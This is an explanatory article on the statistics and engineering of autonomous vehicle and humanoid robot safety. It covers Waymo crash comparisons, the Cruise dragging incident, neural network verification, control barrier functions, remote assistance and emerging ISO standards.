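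If trials are independent and each has a chance $p$ of failure, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The Unitree G1 that got up from a mat in all ten attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, because a robot that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The larger Tiangong recovered from all 38 falls in which its policy stayed in control, so the same calculation gives it an upper limit of 7.6% for such falls.

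### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

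Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A count of $x$ random events varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. Reducing this to 20% requires a count of 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Developers could not collect such evidence before putting the cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are in use.

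Fleets have since become much larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a total of 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months and 8.8 billion in about 44 years.

But Waymo's record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. If this were the only death in 271 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average for human drivers. That average is a poor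 benchmark for a city taxi because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. Waymo does not report a separate result for fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven enough miles for one.

### Waymo's latest figures

Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

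| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published reductions and treat the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, it also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

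The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three of the five areas because it had none there. These zeros are not equally strong evidence, since the rule of three gives a higher upper limit on the true crash rate where Waymo drove fewer miles. All rates in the table are per million miles.

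| Area | Miles driven | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is clearly below the human rate. Austin is borderline, because a two-sided interval, which also allows for a surprisingly bad record, replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7 and would put the limit just above the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of a clean record over the same distance.

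The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million of these miles, about a fifth of the total. Waymo did the research itself and uses the same methods for its later figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

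### An independent comparison

Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' institute that tested reflective clothing, reached a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025, companies had to report to NHTSA even trivial bumps that people would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which a light knock can break.

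This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. The results varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

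Teoh and colleagues also explain that front-to-rear collisions have fallen least because a car has limited control over the driver behind it. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. Waymo said the study validated its own analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The agreement is reassuring, but the study is still a preprint, and both comparisons use mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied.

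The companies' written descriptions in those reports can leave out a lot. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, whether each crash was worth reporting to the police. In 46% of the crashes where a separate field on the form named a police force, the description did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting. Teoh and colleagues also used some of the separate fields, such as the one for airbags, so omissions from the descriptions probably affect their count less.

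### Empty cars and average drivers

Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, with nobody inside to be hurt. Among driverless crashes serious enough to compare with police records, someone was injured in 14% when the car was empty, 44% when it carried a passenger and 28% overall. For human-driven cars, the figure was 66%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the overall driverless injury rate and the human-driven one.

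That gap concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, but it allows a rough test of Waymo's 82% reduction. If every empty car had carried a passenger, and injuries had risen in the proportion Jang found, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72%. If the correction for unreported human crashes is also removed, the reduction falls to 59%, which is still large. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much as injury crashes.

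Other critics object to the human benchmark. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some argue that comparing a new car full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring the difference its cars make on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

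Emergency braking cannot explain most of the difference. By Waymo's figures, it halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars also changes the result little. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for the whole human-driven fleet, and 90% fewer than for recent models. But drivers of recent models can be distracted too, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

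### Why the crash rate misses closed lanes

Infobae reports that Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo over the collision in Santa Monica, also argues that aggregate safety figures can work as public relations that play down unusual failures. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes are failures of this kind. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports both the ban and the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which showed Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. The department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

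The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so a fatal freeway crash would not appear in it. Entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash on any road. Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix in May 2026 because of construction zones, but Tucson.com found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in NHTSA's crash data.

Even if the comparison included freeways, a few collisions would barely change it. Waymo's eleven recent entries caused no collisions. If one in five had injured somebody, they would have added about two injury crashes to the 183, an increase of 1%. If both crashes had killed or seriously injured road workers, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to five. A regulator who watched only the crash rate would have to wait for those injuries before acting.

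### Why evidence ages

The rule of three also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The assumption failed for Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 56 million miles before a software release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. Those miles provided no evidence about the fault because the faulty software did not yet exist.

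The strictest approach is to restart the count after every software update. In early 2026 Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. A month without a serious-injury crash would put the upper limit on the rate of such crashes at 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. If Waymo released new software every month, it could never establish a much lower limit for any one version.

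Counting all the old miles in full is too generous. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that an update changes nothing important and think there is a 5% chance that it makes crashes ten times as frequent. The expected crash rate after the update is then

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45$$

times the old one. Another billion miles with the old software would pin down the old rate more precisely, but would not reduce the 1.45. Only checks on the update itself can do that. Waymo pools all its releases in the comparison, partly because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and uses other methods to decide whether a release is ready.

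A move to a new city raises the same problem. Insurers often combine old and new experience with a credibility weight $Z$:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{old rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n + K}$$

Here $n$ is the distance driven in the new place, and $K$ is larger when the insurer expects the two places to be more alike. Suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and five in its first two million miles in a new city, or 2.5 per million. If $K$ is eight million miles, $Z$ is 0.2 and the estimate is 1.06 crashes per million miles. The result depends on $K$, which the insurer chooses by judging how similar the cities are before there is much evidence.

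A driving record from city streets is weak evidence of reliability on freeways, because a car at 65 mph has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph and needs a much longer distance to stop. Testing also has to start again when a humanoid gets a new walking policy, which would take the ten robots another 38 days.

### Failures of a new kind

Even an unchanged machine in a familiar city meets new kinds of situations. The Good-Turing estimate, applied earlier to Waymo's first freeway closures, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as $n_1/n$, where $n_1$ is the number of the $n$ events so far that are the only ones of their kind. If we pick one of those $n$ events at random and remove it from the log, the chance that no other event in the log is of its kind is $n_1/n$. The next event is compared with $n$ events instead of $n-1$, so its chance of being new is about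 the same.

In this invented example, a robotaxi company has recorded 1,000 times when a car got stuck or did something wrong and sorted them into 200 kinds.

| How often each kind occurred | Number of kinds | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 120 | 120 |
| 2 to 10 times | 70 | 280 |
| More than 10 times | 10 | 600 |

The chance that the next event is of a new kind is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. Fixing the ten most common kinds would prevent about 60% of future events, and fixing the other 190 would prevent about 28% more. The remaining 12% will come from kinds that are not in the log, so even fixing all 200 kinds perfectly would make failures only about eight times rarer.

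When there are many rare kinds of event, collecting more events lowers the chance of a new kind only slowly. If the log grew to 10,000 events and 500 kinds had occurred once, the chance that the next event would be a new kind would be 5%. Ten times as many events would have cut that chance by a little more than half. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be, because a car that stops for a fallen kite and one that drives into a closed lane each count as one event.

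### Making danger common in a simulator

Engineers can simulate some rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. Kalra and Paddock proposed simulators and scenario tests as supplements to road driving, GlobalSpec reports. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so engineers use a method called importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events far more common than they really are and then correct the results for the difference.

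Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. After $N$ runs, the estimated chance of a crash is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. Each crash counts for less the more the simulator exaggerated how often that situation occurs.

Suppose a child runs out once every 100,000 times a car passes a row of parked vehicles. Engineers put a child in half of 2,000 simulated passes, and 40 of those runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.5$, or 0.00002, so the estimated crash rate is $40 \times 0.00002/2{,}000$, or four crashes in ten million passes. If children appeared only at the real rate, it would take about 100 million runs to produce 40 crashes.

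The weights can also make the estimate unstable. Passes without a child are about twice as common in reality as in the simulator, so a crash in one of those runs would have a weight of about 2. A single such crash would raise the estimate from four in ten million to about one in a thousand. Engineers would then need many more runs without a child to find out whether the crash came from a common fault or was a freak case.

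Extra runs cannot correct a wrong value of $p(x)$. If children run out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash risk is three times the estimate. Extra runs also cannot correct the error if the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones.

Waymo took a simpler approach to testing dangerous situations by reconstructing fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes, but it cannot reveal crashes that the software might cause and a person would not, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

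If nobody has put a situation into the simulator, its $q(x)$ is zero. It never comes up in a run, so it adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its real probability. If a simulator contained cones, lorries and road workers but no traffic breaks, in which a police car weaves across the lanes to hold back traffic, a billion runs would give no information about how a Waymo behaves in one.

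## Proofs, monitors and fallbacks

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, whereas road tests and simulations check them one at a time. But a proof can do this only if engineers can write down exactly which situations it applies to. In all other situations, a car or robot needs a way to detect that something has gone wrong and a safe response.

### What a proof about a network covers

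A verification tool takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. It tries to prove that every allowed input gives an output that meets the condition. If it finds an input that does not, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it can do neither in the time available, whether the network always meets the condition remains unknown.

Many proof tools calculate the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes $3x$, another computes $2x$, and the output is $3x - 2x$. The tool has to prove that the output is always above 0.1. The first neuron lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2, so the tool can only conclude that the output is between 0 and 1. The output actually equals $x$, but this calculation doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same input. If the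 tool splits the input range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the lower limits on the output become 0.2 and 0.3, and the proof succeeds. In a real network each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about a million billion.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest annual contest between such tools, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The largest network had 138 million adjustable numbers, which is big enough to be useful, but the sets of inputs were mostly very small. In one group of problems, a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is how far it would move in ten microseconds if the robot were walking at one metre per second.

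The contest also included an object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO, which took images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools had to prove that after any small change to the image, at least one box would still detect the same object with enough confidence. A detector could meet this condition and still report pedestrians who weren't there, because the condition doesn't limit false alarms.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to make proofs possible, using small photographs in ten categories. One classifier labelled 84% of the photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a tool could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to two steps out of 255. Another classifier, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labelled 57% correctly, with a proof for 35%. Ordinary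 networks label well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

The tools can contain bugs too. Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and they included problems with known answers to catch false proofs. An AI coding assistant, which the developers used for two months, did most of the work on the second-place tool. Even a correct proof may not hold exactly in practice, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers.

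### Why nobody can verify "every pedestrian"

An engineer can describe every image within two brightness steps of a given photograph using two inequalities per colour value. People can recognise a pedestrian in an image, but nobody knows how to write a formula that describes every image containing one, so engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians instead.

Combining many small sets around photographs does not solve this. If a pedestrian in a black coat stands against a white wall and the camera shifts by one pixel, the pixel values along the edge of the coat can change by nearly 255 steps. The new image is far outside the set around the old one, although it shows the same person in almost the same place.

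One partial solution is to let a second network define the inputs. In another of the contest's problems, a network draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead. It takes five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance requested. This replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers and allows much larger changes to the scene. But the proof covers only the pictures that the drawing network can produce, so it would leave out a pickup towed backwards at an angle if that network never learned to draw one.

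Proofs are more practical for software that receives physical quantities instead of images. A long-standing set of problems in the contest uses networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid another. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can define "every approaching aircraft" using those five numbers, but a proof about the network's advice still assumes that the numbers are right.

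### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also put a provable limit on a controller, whatever network proposes the movements. They choose a formula $h(x)$, called a control barrier function, that is zero or positive when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. The controller may then do anything that satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not fall at all. If the rule always holds, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

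Take a car that approaches a stationary lorry at speed $v$ and has to stop at least two metres short of it. If $d$ is the distance to the lorry and $a$ the hardest braking available, a suitable formula is

$$h = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

When the car brakes at a rate $u$, $\dot{h}$ is $-v + vu/a$. Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives the least braking that it permits:

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

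Suppose the car is doing 18 metres per second (40 mph), $a$ is 7 metres per second squared and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 45 metres from the lorry, the right-hand side is negative and the car need not brake. At 40 metres, $h$ is 14.9 and the car must brake at 1.2 metres per second squared or more. At 25.1 metres, $h$ is zero and the car must brake as hard as it can. The planner can choose any action within these limits, so the rule can be applied to the output of a large network without anyone having to understand the network.

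The guarantee depends on the software's estimate of the state being right. Suppose that when the lorry comes into view, the software estimates that it is 25.1 metres away, but it is really 22.1 metres away. The car brakes fully and the calculated $h$ never drops below zero, yet the car hits the lorry at about 8 mph. Overestimating how hard the car can brake also voids the guarantee, as it does for Mobileye's following distance.

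Engineers can subtract an allowance from $h$ to cover such errors. An allowance of three metres would keep the proof valid despite the distance error in this example, but the proof would still fail if the detector missed the lorry.

For a standing humanoid, $h$ can be the distance from the capture point forward to the toes. By pressing on its toes, the robot can make $\dot{h}$ equal to $\omega h$, where $\omega$ depends on its height. This rate is positive while $h$ is positive, so the robot can always move back from the limit. A sudden push can make $h$ negative even if the controller follows all its rules, and the robot then has to step.

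Engineers can also train a network to act as the barrier and then verify it. Ladner and colleagues include such networks in their work, and each network must meet its safety conditions everywhere in a bounded set of states. Each state consists of only two to six numbers, far fewer than a humanoid's joint angles and speeds.

### Conformal prediction

An allowance of three metres is only as good as the evidence for it. Conformal prediction is a way to choose such an allowance from data without knowing anything about how the network works. Engineers collect $n$ examples that they did not use in training, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share $1-\delta$ of new cases, they use the error in position

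$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 measured distances and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the software reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres. This works because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

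The argument holds only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose a tenth of the examples came from fog, and the allowance covers 94% of cases in clear air and 54% in fog. The average is the promised 90%. In a month when half the driving is in fog, the average falls to 74%. Coverage in fog was below 90% even before the weather changed. Engineers who know how much more common fog has become can give the foggy examples more weight, but they can't do this for a change they haven't noticed.

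High coverage also needs a lot of data. The position $k$ can't be greater than $n$, so guaranteeing at most one error in a million cases takes at least 999,999 examples. The guarantee also applies to only one case at a time, and successive frames are so alike that a car can't assume the errors will average out while it brakes.

Two of the tools that Ladner and colleagues tested offer a conformal method as well as exact proofs. The conformal method works better on large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

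### Two sensors with a shared weakness

Adding a second sensor seems an easier way to get to one in a million. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both. If $p$ is the miss rate and $\beta$ the shared part, the chance that both miss is about

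$$\beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

With $p$ at 0.001 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000008. The two sensors therefore miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely change that rate, but cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce it to about one in 90,000.

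Fog is one shared cause of failure, but many others come from the design. Two cameras may look through the same dirty windscreen, and a camera and a lidar may draw power from the same cable. Running two copies of a network on separate computers protects against a failed chip, but both copies will misread the same image in the same way. A separate program that checks the planned path can't account for a pedestrian if it gets its list of objects from the detector that missed her.

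### When pulling over is the wrong response

A car needs a fallback when it detects that it is in trouble, through a failed sensor check, an impact or an alarm from a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs. The usual aim is what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", generally a stable stop. The car may have to keep driving to reach one, and in October 2023 a car that kept driving for this reason badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

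The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. A woman had started to cross against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
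|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel makes the software end the manoeuvre |
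| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator confirms the distance. When it published the report, Cruise said that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which would have put the woman beside the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had also failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged the car's own position.

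The fallback therefore depended on the same perception software that had just lost track of a pedestrian. When the car stopped the second time, the software had still not recognised her, although one of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel. Without the slipping wheel, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. This car waited a twentieth of a second after striking something that might have been a person. Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic had encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. A stationary car on a fast road may get hit from behind, but this one was on a city street with a 25 mph limit.

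California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### When every car asks for help at once

Stopping and waiting for help can also go wrong. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over and park.

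A system that normally works well can fail within minutes if requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. In an invented example, a fleet sends an average of 1,000 requests an hour. If they arrive independently, the hourly number typically varies by about 32, so enough staff for 1,100 will almost always keep up. If a power cut raises demand to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,900 an hour. After ten minutes, more than 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait about 17 minutes. The staffing calculation contained the same mistake as the calculation for two sensors, because it treated requests with a common cause as independent.

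The power cut also affected the connection to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the road. Some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may need to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

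Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called the stalls an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. That seems fair, though the software determined when the cars requested human help. Waymo is addressing this by telling the cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but people will also correct fewer of the cars' mistakes.

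### What remote assistance can and cannot do

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that remote assistance is essential to the safety of today's robotaxis. Companies tend to describe it as optional advice. He replies that there will always be situations missing from the training data, and that people supply the common sense to deal with them. This works only if four things go right:

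- The car has to know when to ask. Learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so it may act wrongly without asking.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including anything important that happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
- The assistant has to be right, because a car that has asked whether a light is red can't check the answer.

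The Cruise car failed to detect that it needed help and moved off without requesting it. During the power cut, the cars requested help, but the staff had too little time to answer every request. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes also seem to have failed to detect that they needed help.

Koopman goes too far in saying that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. A person may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and at 40 mph a car travels 180 metres in ten seconds. No remote assistant could have helped when a child appeared from behind a car in Santa Monica. Remote assistance is useful mainly when a car has already stopped or can safely stop, and the car must handle sudden emergencies alone.

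He also wants companies to plan staffing for surges such as those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes. This would be expensive, since most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Companies could instead limit how many cars operate when a storm is coming, but they can't do that for an earthquake.

### Emergency stops on two legs

A stopped car stays where it is, and most factory machines come to rest when an emergency stop button cuts the power to their motors. But a humanoid that loses power has no torque at its ankles, knees or hips, so its legs fold and it falls.

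Brakes that lock the joints would stop the legs from folding, but they wouldn't always keep the robot upright. A humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and moving forward at one metre per second has a capture point about 30 centimetres ahead of its body. If its joints lock while its body is above an ankle and its toes extend only 18 centimetres in front, it tips over its toes. To stay upright, it would have to take another step before locking its joints, which requires power and working software.

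A safer way to stop a humanoid is therefore to have it kneel or sit down under its own control before its motors switch off. This helps if the fault is in a camera or a radio link, but not if the battery has failed or the robot must stop at once because it is crushing someone's hand.

In 2026 a humanoid robot carried a tray to a presenter at the Computex trade fair in Taipei and then collapsed at his feet. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near* describes it as falling lifelessly and suggests that an onboard error or an empty battery may have caused the fall. Qualcomm, which made the robot's chip but not the robot, later said that a communication glitch had triggered a controlled shutdown and that the safety systems had worked as intended. It said the robot had carried out a "safe-collapse" sequence, in which it lowers itself to its knees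 to protect its surroundings.

The company has published no data to support its explanation. It may well be true, since a robot with power left could kneel in this way. But a planned collapse is safe only if nobody is standing where the robot comes down, and this robot collapsed right in front of the presenter.

*Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (Automation World, 2026) uses ISO 13849-1 to assess how reliable a humanoid's balance must be. This standard grades the safety functions of machines from "a" to "e" by how often they fail dangerously. The author, David Brandt, concludes that preventing falls requires at least grade c in a controlled workplace and grade e where a fall could injure someone badly. He is chief technology officer of a company that makes robot arms, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

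Grade c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and grade e allows fewer than one per ten million. By the rule of three, to prove either grade by testing alone, robots would have to run without a dangerous failure for a million hours for grade c and 30 million for grade e. A thousand robots running nonstop would need about six weeks for grade c and more than three years for grade e. Engineers normally avoid such tests by calculating the failure rate from the known rates of parts such as switches and relays, but no such rate is known for a learned walking policy.

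### What the safety standards require

Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond faults to cases where a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, calls these functional insufficiencies. It requires developers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the design or restrict its use. They must also test known dangerous situations and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so developers have to justify their own limit.

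UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For example, a developer might claim that the car stops for floodwater and support this with test results and an analysis of the sensor data that deep water produces. The standard lists hazards and topics the argument must address, and calls for independent assessment and continued checks of the company's assumptions once the cars are on the road. It does not prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles. Koopman was one of its main authors.

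A safety case makes it easier to find the weak point in an argument. If a claim about closed lanes rests on the assumption that the car recognises them, each drive into a closed lane is evidence against that assumption, whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the company writes the argument, and an assessor can easily miss a hazard the company left out. US federal rules do not require driverless cars to meet either standard.

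Balancing robots do not yet have a standard of their own. In its proposal for one, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) noted that its standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and its standard for service robots does not apply in factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO says the standard will set safety requirements for all their significant hazards, in normal use and foreseeable misuse. In June 2026 the experts developing it were still consulting on a committee draft, so its requirements could change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, told a conference in Seoul that the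 project won approval in May 2025 and that publication was planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A separate second part is to cover how to set up these robots safely for particular jobs.
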